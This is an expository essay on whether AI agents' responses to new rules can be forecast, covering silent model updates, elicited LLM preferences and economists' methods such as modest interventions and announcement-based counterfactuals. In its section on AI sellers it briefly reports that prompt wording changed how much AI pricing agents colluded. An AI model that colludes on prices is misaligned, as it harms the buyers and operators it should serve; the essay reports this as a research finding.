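A model may also be less fixed than its name suggests. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) checked 40 models that were supposed to be frozen. Only 8 kept a stable answer length, usually meaning a trend of less than 0.5% a month. One dated version of GPT-4 gave answers that got about 4% shorter each month for more than six months, or nearly a quarter in all. The paper treats such trends as a sign that someone changed how the model was served, which can include its hidden instructions and settings as well as its weights. But some of the largest trends belong to models with published weights, whose makers can't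 quietly alter the copies that others hold. Changes in what users asked may account for part of the trends, since the analysis controlled only for question length and whether the question was in English.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a sharper break in a measure of how strongly an AI evaluator and the agents that adapt to it are coupled. With one dated version of GPT-4o, the measure averaged 1.18 in May 2026. In June, the same procedure with the same version gave exactly 0 in all eight runs. The researchers call a silent update the only plausible explanation, but they cannot see the provider's system and present the result as a single case.

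Many operators request a model by a general name, which the provider can point at a newer model, rather than by a dated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

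### Asking language models what they prefer

If an AI agent had stable preferences of its own, an analyst could measure them directly and use them as an economist uses a household's. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred.

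They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model prefers. Each utility has an average and a variance, because a model does not always give the same answer. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((average of x − average of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. They also rarely went round in circles, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, the chance of such a cycle was below 1%.

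Language models were less consistent in a test that asked for amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models make judgments such as how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. For instance, a model might judge that a traveller would pay $40 more for flight A than for B, and $30 more for B than for C, but only $50 more for A than for C. These answers agree on the ranking, so they would pass a test for cycles. But they don't show whether the traveller would take C at a discount of $60, which is the kind of question a price change raises. The study is little evidence about any preferences of the model's own, because the judgments concern a user's preferences, but a shopping agent would act on them.

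Coherent preferences may also have no influence outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the choice experiment with seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low.

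In 51.2% of comparisons, judges who could not see the promise preferred the work a model did for an outcome it had said it favoured, a rate indistinguishable from chance. The favoured outcome did not clearly improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a plain instruction to make a strong effort improved it in 25. The models could evidently do better work, but the chance to bring about the outcome they favoured did not lead them to do it.

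This gap is serious because economists use preferences mainly to predict how people will respond to new incentives. It may not extend to every kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused. In Zhou and Ackerman's own experiment, models also did worse work when success was tied to a harmful cause, so they did not ignore consequences altogether.

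Other studies found stability over time. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) let models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Some values appeared in most runs of every model, and no model developed a value that favoured deception or seeking power. The paper warns that these are stated values, which do not guarantee behaviour. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with assigned values in a series of conversations. For GPT-4o, 1.9% of these characters shifted noticeably from the values they had shown in their first two conversations, compared with 6.4% for a small Gemma model. Even so, the mix of values in the simulated society moved away from the one the researchers had intended. A shift that happens before the first measurement does not count as drift, so an analyst could find that each agent is stable and still be wrong about the population.

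Preferences are least likely to last when one version of a model replaces another. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested the trustworthiness of three generations of each of four openly available model families. Scores moved by an average of 8 percentage points between one generation and the next, about 3.6 times the movement expected if nothing had changed. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) placed models on ten dimensions of human values and found that later, larger models in the Qwen family clustered more tightly than earlier ones. An estimate of the Qwen family's values from one generation would have been a poor guide to the next.

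### When the constants change with the policy

An AI agent's owners can change its goals, weights and measured preferences, and a new policy may give them a reason to do so. Suppose the purchasing chain moves to λ = 2, and the sellers' managers find that the larger swings in orders exhaust their staff. They edit their agents' instructions to charge 75 cents for each extra unit the agents expect. On a day with z = 10, the price is then 10 + 0.75 × 2 × 10 = $25. In the old records, the price on such a day was $15, and the structural model forecast $20, so the model predicted only half of the rise.

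Retraining can also change a model's utilities. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its choices matched those of a simulated assembly of citizens, which reduced its political bias even in new situations. They present this as a way to control AI systems, but it also means that the utilities measured today depend partly on the developer's choices. If a regulator set a new standard for political balance, developers might retrain their models to meet it, and a forecast based on the old utilities would miss that response.

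Technology can change too. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) is a position paper about AI agents that compete for work. In it, an agent's productivity depends partly on its earlier decisions, because it can use computing time to improve itself or accept badly paid jobs to learn from them. If clients began to pay twice as much for legal translation, such an agent would have a reason to get better at it. An economist who had estimated its skill before the change would have measured something that depends on the policy.

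One response is to look for a constant in the people who instruct the agents. The sellers' owners wanted profit both before and after they edited the instructions. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers. Profit is a more durable goal than 50 cents a unit, but a less informative one. To forecast the $25, the economist would have to model the managers, including what they know about their staff and how soon they notice the problem. Fernández-Villaverde adds that a structural model should allow for the chance that policymakers will change the rules again. If the managers expect λ to be back at 1 next month, they might not edit the instructions.

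### Are the economist's constants any deeper?

Economists have the same difficulty with people. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some models built from supposedly deep parameters were less stable than the old equations. Henschen (2025), in *Some problems of causal inference in agent-based macroeconomics*, objects to the assumptions of such models, including that agents are identical and have rational expectations. If these assumptions are false, a parameter labeled a preference may also reflect things the model leaves out, and it can then change with the policy.

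Agent-based models simulate many different people or firms that follow their own rules. They do not rely on these assumptions, but Henschen argues that they have another problem. In a prominent example, firms forecast demand partly from their sales in the last two periods. Real expectations are probably neither fully rational nor this simple, and economists cannot measure them to find out to what extent they are either. A simulation may reproduce familiar patterns, such as short recessions, but indefinitely many causal mechanisms could produce the same patterns.

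The owner of a selling agent can ask a copy of it what order it expects tomorrow, but the answer is only a stated forecast. Zhou and Ackerman's results give a reason to check whether the agent's prices follow from that forecast before treating it as the agent's expectation.

Another proposal is to let the simulated agents learn. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps mitigate the Lucas critique. In its framework, one program sets the rules while others learn how to act under them. In one test, a simulated government chose tax rates, and households that could see the rates learned how much to work and save. Older simulations needed retraining whenever the tax changed, but these households learned a single decision rule that takes the tax rate as an input. They worked less, earned higher wages and consumed more than households in an economy without taxes.

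The households can adapt to a new tax, but the modeller chooses their reward function. In ADAGE, a household's reward is the logarithm of its consumption minus a penalty for hours worked. In a simplified version with one period, no saving and a flat tax, a 20% tax multiplies consumption by 0.8, which subtracts the same amount from the logarithm however long the household works. The best number of hours is therefore the same at every tax rate. If the reward were instead consumption minus half the square of hours, with a wage of 1, the household would work 0.8 units of time at a 20% tax and 0.6 at a 40% tax.

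Agents that learned perfectly would find the right answer in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from the reward formula. ADAGE replaces the economist's calculation of the best response with learning, but it still assumes that policy does not change preferences. To choose between the two formulas, the modeller would need data on how real households changed their working hours when taxes changed.

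## Can the effect of a new rule be predicted without a full model of the agents?

The household simulation in the last section required a formula for what people want, and an analyst who chose the wrong formula would forecast the wrong response to a tax. Economists have also tried to forecast from records of how people reacted to earlier changes, without specifying their goals. These methods still assume something about the agents, but less than a full model does.

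### Changes too small to notice

People change their plans in response to a new rule only if they notice it. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) asked how far a central bank can depart from its usual policy before people notice and change their plans.

In their model economy, the bank follows one of two rules for the growth of money and occasionally switches between them. People know both rules and how often the bank switches, but they have to infer from money growth which rule is in force. An adviser uses equations estimated from a period under one rule to forecast the effects of a departure from it. The equations capture the direct effects but miss those that arise when people change their beliefs about which rule is in force.

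Leeper and Zha call a departure modest if its direct effects are ordinary. They divide its forecast effect on a variable such as output by the typical size of the effects of the bank's usual random departures over the same period. A result near or beyond 2 or −2 is a warning that the departure may not be modest. The table shows this statistic over four years in their simulations, along with the effect of changed beliefs in the same units. A "typical shock" is a one-month departure of the usual size.

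| Departure | Statistic for output | Effect of changed beliefs on output |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of a typical shock every month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| Eight typical shocks a month for 4 months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| One-third of a typical shock every month for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| As in the top row, but the other rule usually lasts 1 year instead of 10 | 3.45 | −1.20 |
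| As in the top row, but the two rules are much more alike | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The departures in the top two rows add up to the same total. With the small, persistent departure in the top row, people's confidence that the old rule still holds falls from 98% to 4%, and their response cancels the gain in output. With the large, brief departure, people quickly conclude that the rule has changed, but change their minds again when the shocks stop. Leeper and Zha conclude that a small, persistent departure is more likely to spoil a forecast than a large, brief one.

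The bottom row shows a false alarm, because the statistic is high but beliefs hardly change. An operator can tolerate false alarms, but a low statistic when beliefs do change is more worrying. Leeper and Zha say this can happen in special circumstances if people were initially unsure of the rule.

A modest policy change can still matter. In October 1990, Federal Reserve officials disagreed about whether to ease policy. Leeper and Zha calculate that raising interest rates to about 8.9% over the next four months, instead of letting them fall to 6.9% as the Fed did, would have counted as modest but would have raised the forecast chance of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%. Holding rates at 8.2% for four years would have been far from modest, with a statistic of about −7 for output.

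In the packaging market, the unforeseen part of an order is typically about 4 units in either direction. If the purchasing agent adds d extra units a day for K days without saying so, the extra orders total d × K, while the unforeseen parts typically add up to about 4√K. A modesty statistic for orders is the ratio of the two, d√K/4. An operator who wants to keep it no higher than 2 can add up to 4 units a day for 4 days, but only half a unit a day for 256 days. That leaves little room for a lasting change when a normal order is 100 units.

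Sellers that reason faster do not necessarily reduce this room. The people in Leeper and Zha's model already draw the best possible conclusion from the data, so a faster AI with the same data would do no better. Suppose the sellers are 98% sure that nothing has changed, and the only alternative they consider is one extra unit a day. If the agent does add that unit, they will typically need about 125 days of data to think a change is as likely as not.

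AI sellers can, however, get more information. If one vendor's software sells to 25 shops in the chain and each adds a unit, the software would reach even odds in about 5 days. If it can read the purchasing agent's instructions, it needs no orders. Language models that rely heavily on the history they were shown could instead take longer than 125 days. The operator cannot work out the margin from the old records without knowing what information the sellers have and how they use it.

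### Combining past announcements

In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) propose predicting the effects of larger changes from past episodes in which people learned in advance that policy would depart from its rule.

Suppose the purchasing agent follows λ = 1, and the chain has sometimes told the sellers the evening before that it will order more than the rule implies. When it announced 4 extra units, the price was $2 higher than it would otherwise have been, so each announced unit adds 50 cents. A standing increase of 10 units that the sellers know about should then add $5. The same calculation works for a change of λ. On a day with z = 10, if λ changes from 1 to 2, the sellers expect 10 more units, so the price should rise from $15 to $20. A structural model gave the same answer, but it required knowing that sellers want profit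 and pay for overtime.

The calculation assumes that sellers care only about how many units they expect to be ordered, not whether the orders come from an announcement or a rule. McKay and Wolf state a general form of this assumption, that policy affects people only through its expected path. They show that it holds in many models economists use, including some whose households differ widely from one another and some in which people are not fully rational.

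An announcement's timing also matters. Suppose the sellers keep extra staff on call the day before a large order. If the chain announces today that it will order 4 extra units tomorrow, the price rises by 40 cents today and $2 tomorrow. A standing increase of 10 units a day raises every day's price by $6, with $5 for that day's order and $1 for the next day's. An analyst who had seen only same-day announcements would forecast $5. If the sellers planned a month ahead, the analyst would need data on announcements made at every lead time up to a month.

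Central banks present a further difficulty, because their interest rates depend on inflation, which depends on interest rates. Suppose that after a rise in oil prices, inflation is 2 points above normal and the bank has raised its rate by 3 points, following a rule of 1.5 for 1. Suppose also that past policy shocks which raised the rate by 1 point lowered inflation by 0.4. To find what a rule of 2 for 1 would have done, the analyst looks for a shock of size s that makes the outcome fit the new rule:

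3 + s = 2 × (2 − 0.4s).

The solution is s = 0.56, so the rate rises by 3.56 points and inflation by 1.78. The analyst can calculate this without knowing how households and firms make decisions.

This example covers one period. With two periods, the analyst needs a shock today and news today about the next period, and solves for both together. An earlier method by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha would instead add a new surprise in the second period. McKay and Wolf point out that people would not have expected that surprise when they made their first-period decisions, so the method is still open to Lucas's objection.

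### When announcements are few

Reproducing every possible path over T periods takes T different kinds of announcement, and no economy has had that many. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the combination of known shocks that comes closest to the new rule. For American monetary policy, they use one set of shocks that moved interest rates briefly and another that moved them gradually to estimate how the economy would respond to a particular investment shock under several rules. The two sets reproduce most of the rules quite accurately, but not a rule that holds the interest rate fixed.

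The approximation can also be poor. Suppose the chain has only announced one kind of change, with 4 extra units on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. Multiplying this pattern by 3.33 gives the closest match to 10 extra units a day, which is about 13, 7 and 3. If sellers respond only to the same day's order, the analyst will forecast price rises of about $6.70, $3.30 and $1.70, when the actual rise would be $5 every day. An analyst who knew that only the same day's order mattered could avoid the error, but that knowledge would come from a theory of the sellers.

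Errors in the measured responses matter too. Suppose the chain wants to lower the price by $2 by announcing smaller orders. It estimates that each unit cut lowers the price by 50 cents, but the true figure is equally likely to be 25 or 75 cents. Cutting 4 units, as the estimate implies, lowers the price by $1 or $3. Cutting 3.2 units lowers it by 80 cents or $2.40, and the average squared miss is a fifth smaller. The smaller cut does better because the effect of an error in the estimate grows with the size of the cut.

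*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* compares central bank policies that treat the estimated responses as exact with policies that average over the uncertainty. It measures each policy's loss relative to what a bank that knew the true responses would achieve. The median loss from treating the estimates as exact is about 3 times the loss from averaging when the bank announces its path, and almost 8 times when it acts through repeated surprises. These figures come from simulations based on American data, with normally distributed estimation errors, so they may differ in other settings.

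The paper also applies both approaches to the Federal Reserve at the start of 2006. Acting through surprises would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and it is hard to believe that people would have kept being surprised. With announcements, the analysis could identify only three kinds of shock, so the bank could control expectations only at some distances into the future. When the estimates were treated as exact, the resulting policy changed direction between the two cases.

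### Where the announcement method breaks down

McKay and Wolf assume that responses are linear, so that 10 announced units have 2.5 times the effect of 4. They consider their method suited to comparing ways of responding to ups and downs, but less suited to policies that change the economy's normal state, such as a new inflation target. The rise in average inflation from 2% to 6% in the Phillips curve example is such a change, and so is a permanent increase of 10 units, which raises the average order from 100 to 110. The sellers might meet a brief increase with overtime and a permanent one with a new machine, and past announcements of increases lasting a few days would show only the cost of overtime. The $20 forecast for λ = 2 is safer in this respect, because the average order stays at 100.

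The method also fails if people learn something from the policy that they could not otherwise see. McKay and Wolf's example is Lucas's own early model, in which people have to guess what lies behind the prices they observe. Suppose that in the packaging market only the chain can see the demand index, and that its announcements now cover the whole day's order. The sellers charge 50 cents for each extra unit, plus 20 cents for each point by which they think the index is up, because other customers will be busy too. At λ = 1, each extra unit announced suggests one more point on the index, so it adds 70 cents to the price. At λ = 2, it suggests only half a point and adds 60 cents. If the chain announced an order of 20 extra units under the new rule, an analyst using records from λ = 1 would forecast a price of $24, but the sellers would charge $22.

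AI sellers may break the assumption in other ways. A language model that reads the chain's purchasing policy could respond to its wording, which is not part of any expected path of orders. This is a realistic concern because, in pricing experiments, small changes to a prompt altered how much the agents colluded.

### Trying the rule itself

The operator can also change the rule and observe what happens. In a sequential experiment, the experimenter does this repeatedly, using each result to help choose the next rule. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, mentions two relevant studies. Evan Munro developed a sequential experiment for allocating a treatment among people who respond strategically, and Roshni Sahoo and Stefan Wager studied how to learn a policy when the people subject to it compete with each other.

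The length of each step matters. In the packaging market, the agent earns $8 a day at λ = 1 by departing from the normal order. The table shows the average daily profit if the operator tries slightly different rules, assuming the sellers had 100 days of records before the change and fit a line to all the records they have.

| Rule tried | Before the sellers notice | On day 100 | After they have fully adapted |
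|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 | $7.20 | $7.56 | $7.92 |
| λ = 1.1 | $8.80 | $8.36 | $7.92 |

An operator who stopped the trial after a few days, or even after 100, would conclude that a more responsive agent earns more. Only a long trial shows that λ = 1 is the best rule.

Profits are also noisy. If the index and the unforeseen part of the order follow bell curves, daily profit typically varies by about $14 around its average. The operator would need more than 200,000 days under each rule to distinguish $7.92 from $8.00 by the usual statistical standard. Once the sellers had adapted, a trial of λ = 2 would give a clear answer in a few weeks, but it would cost $8 a day. The operator could learn faster from prices, which in this example contain no noise and directly reflect how the sellers now respond. Forecasting profit from those prices again requires a model, but only of the chain's own business.

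### Using old records when people respond

A bank may not want to test a potentially harmful lending rule on real applicants. In *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) try to predict from past records how a new rule would perform when applicants respond to it.

They assume that a bank tells each rejected applicant about a few possible changes and the chance of a loan after each one. The applicant then makes one of these changes or none, weighing the increase in the chance of a loan against the effort the change takes multiplied by the applicant's sensitivity to effort, α. The bank knows how much effort each change takes but not anyone's α.

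Suppose a bank gives an applicant a 30% chance of a loan. Paying off a card takes 1 unit of effort and raises the chance to 50%, and clearing all debts takes 3 units and raises it to 80%. Let α be the reduction in that chance the applicant would accept to avoid one unit of effort. If the applicant pays off the card, then 0.5 − α must be greater than both 0.3 and 0.8 − 3α, so α lies between 0.15 and 0.20. Suppose a new rule would give a 40% chance for paying off the card, 90% for clearing all debts, and still 30% for doing neither. The bank can predict, without ever having used this rule, that an applicant with α in that range would clear all debts.

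The bank can do this only if it saw the applicant's details before the change. Otherwise, it cannot tell someone who just paid off a card from someone who never had a balance. Vo and colleagues therefore recommend advising individuals after they apply, instead of publishing the rule for everyone to prepare for.

Vo and colleagues estimate how α varies among applicants by assuming its logarithm follows a bell curve whose average depends on the applicant's details. They tested the method with simulated applicants, some based on German credit records. As the number of applicants grew, its estimates approached the true value of the new rule. When they gave the method the wrong figures for α, it gave the wrong value, and more data cannot correct that kind of error.

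Their estimator is "doubly robust", which here means it can tolerate either a wrong model of loan profits or a lack of past cases like those the new rule would produce. It is not protected against errors in the model of how applicants respond, because both parts of the estimator use that model.

Sometimes the bank can tell from its records that it has misjudged how much effort an action takes. If it thought that clearing all debts took only 2 units of effort, no value of α would explain why the applicant just paid off the card. But the bank might not notice an error in the other direction. If it thought that clearing all debts took 4 units, it would infer from the applicant's choice an α between 0.10 and 0.20, which looks reasonable. Under the new rule, the bank would then expect applicants with α above 0.15 to do nothing, although they would in fact clear their debts.

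Vo and colleagues also added 1,000 applicants who sometimes ignored the advice and picked a change at random. The resulting bias shrank as the sample grew, but only because these applicants became a smaller share of it. If they made up a fixed share, the bias would remain.

Bong studies a related problem in which people can become eligible for a treatment without becoming any more likely to benefit from it. For example, applicants to a subsidised credit-building programme can improve their credit records by joining someone else's account. People will do this if they think the treatment is worth it. If everyone can raise their score by the same amount, a higher cutoff corrects for it, just as subtracting $10 did when every loan applicant made five extra calls.

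In the simulations, three groups could raise their scores by 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35. Ignoring this lost about 45% of the possible benefit, mostly by treating people whom the treatment harmed. One higher cutoff for everyone cut the loss to about 4%, and a separate cutoff for each group nearly eliminated it. The results were almost as good when the institution had to use people's past responses to estimate how far they could raise their scores.

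These gains depend on how people are assumed to behave. When Bong made people's responses noisy, some who were far from the cutoff reached it while others who were closer did not, so no single distance fitted the data. A distance measured under one published rule also may not apply to another. If people can easily join someone else's account but can't easily earn more, a cutoff correction that works for a score based on accounts will be too large for one based on income. How hard it is to improve a record can also change, for example if applicants get AI agents to do it for them.

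### When the agents do not settle

Suppose the packaging sellers alternate between price wars, when they raise the price by 25 cents for each extra unit they expect, and truces, when they raise it by 75 cents. Each lasts several months and takes up half the time. If all the chain's announcements came during a price war, the analyst would forecast that a standing increase of 10 units adds $2.50 to the price, but during a truce it adds $7.50. Announcements from several wars and truces would give the correct average of $5, but only if the new rule doesn't affect how often each occurs. If the larger orders make truces take up three-quarters of the time, the average rise is $6.25, and the analyst couldn't learn this from the announcement records.

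McKay and Wolf say that if several outcomes are consistent with the new rule, their method will find one of them, but they do not claim that it will be the one that occurs. Bong's method and that of Vo and colleagues have a similar difficulty, because they take people's costs as given while the rule changes.

The Lucas critique is less of a problem for modest rule changes, because the operator only has to assume that sellers will keep behaving as they recently have during the forecast period. Even then, the past data must come from the same phase of the market, and a small change can have a large effect if sellers are about to start a price war.

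Testing the rule directly requires the fewest assumptions about how the sellers behave. The operator could use λ = 1 in ten towns and λ = 1.1 in ten others at the same time. Comparing the two groups would largely cancel out changes that affect every town, and the difference would include any effect of the rule on how often price wars occur. However, the towns need separate sellers. If one vendor's software sets prices in all twenty, what it learns in one town may change its prices in another. The result would also be an average over the trial, which might not hold after the vendor's next update.
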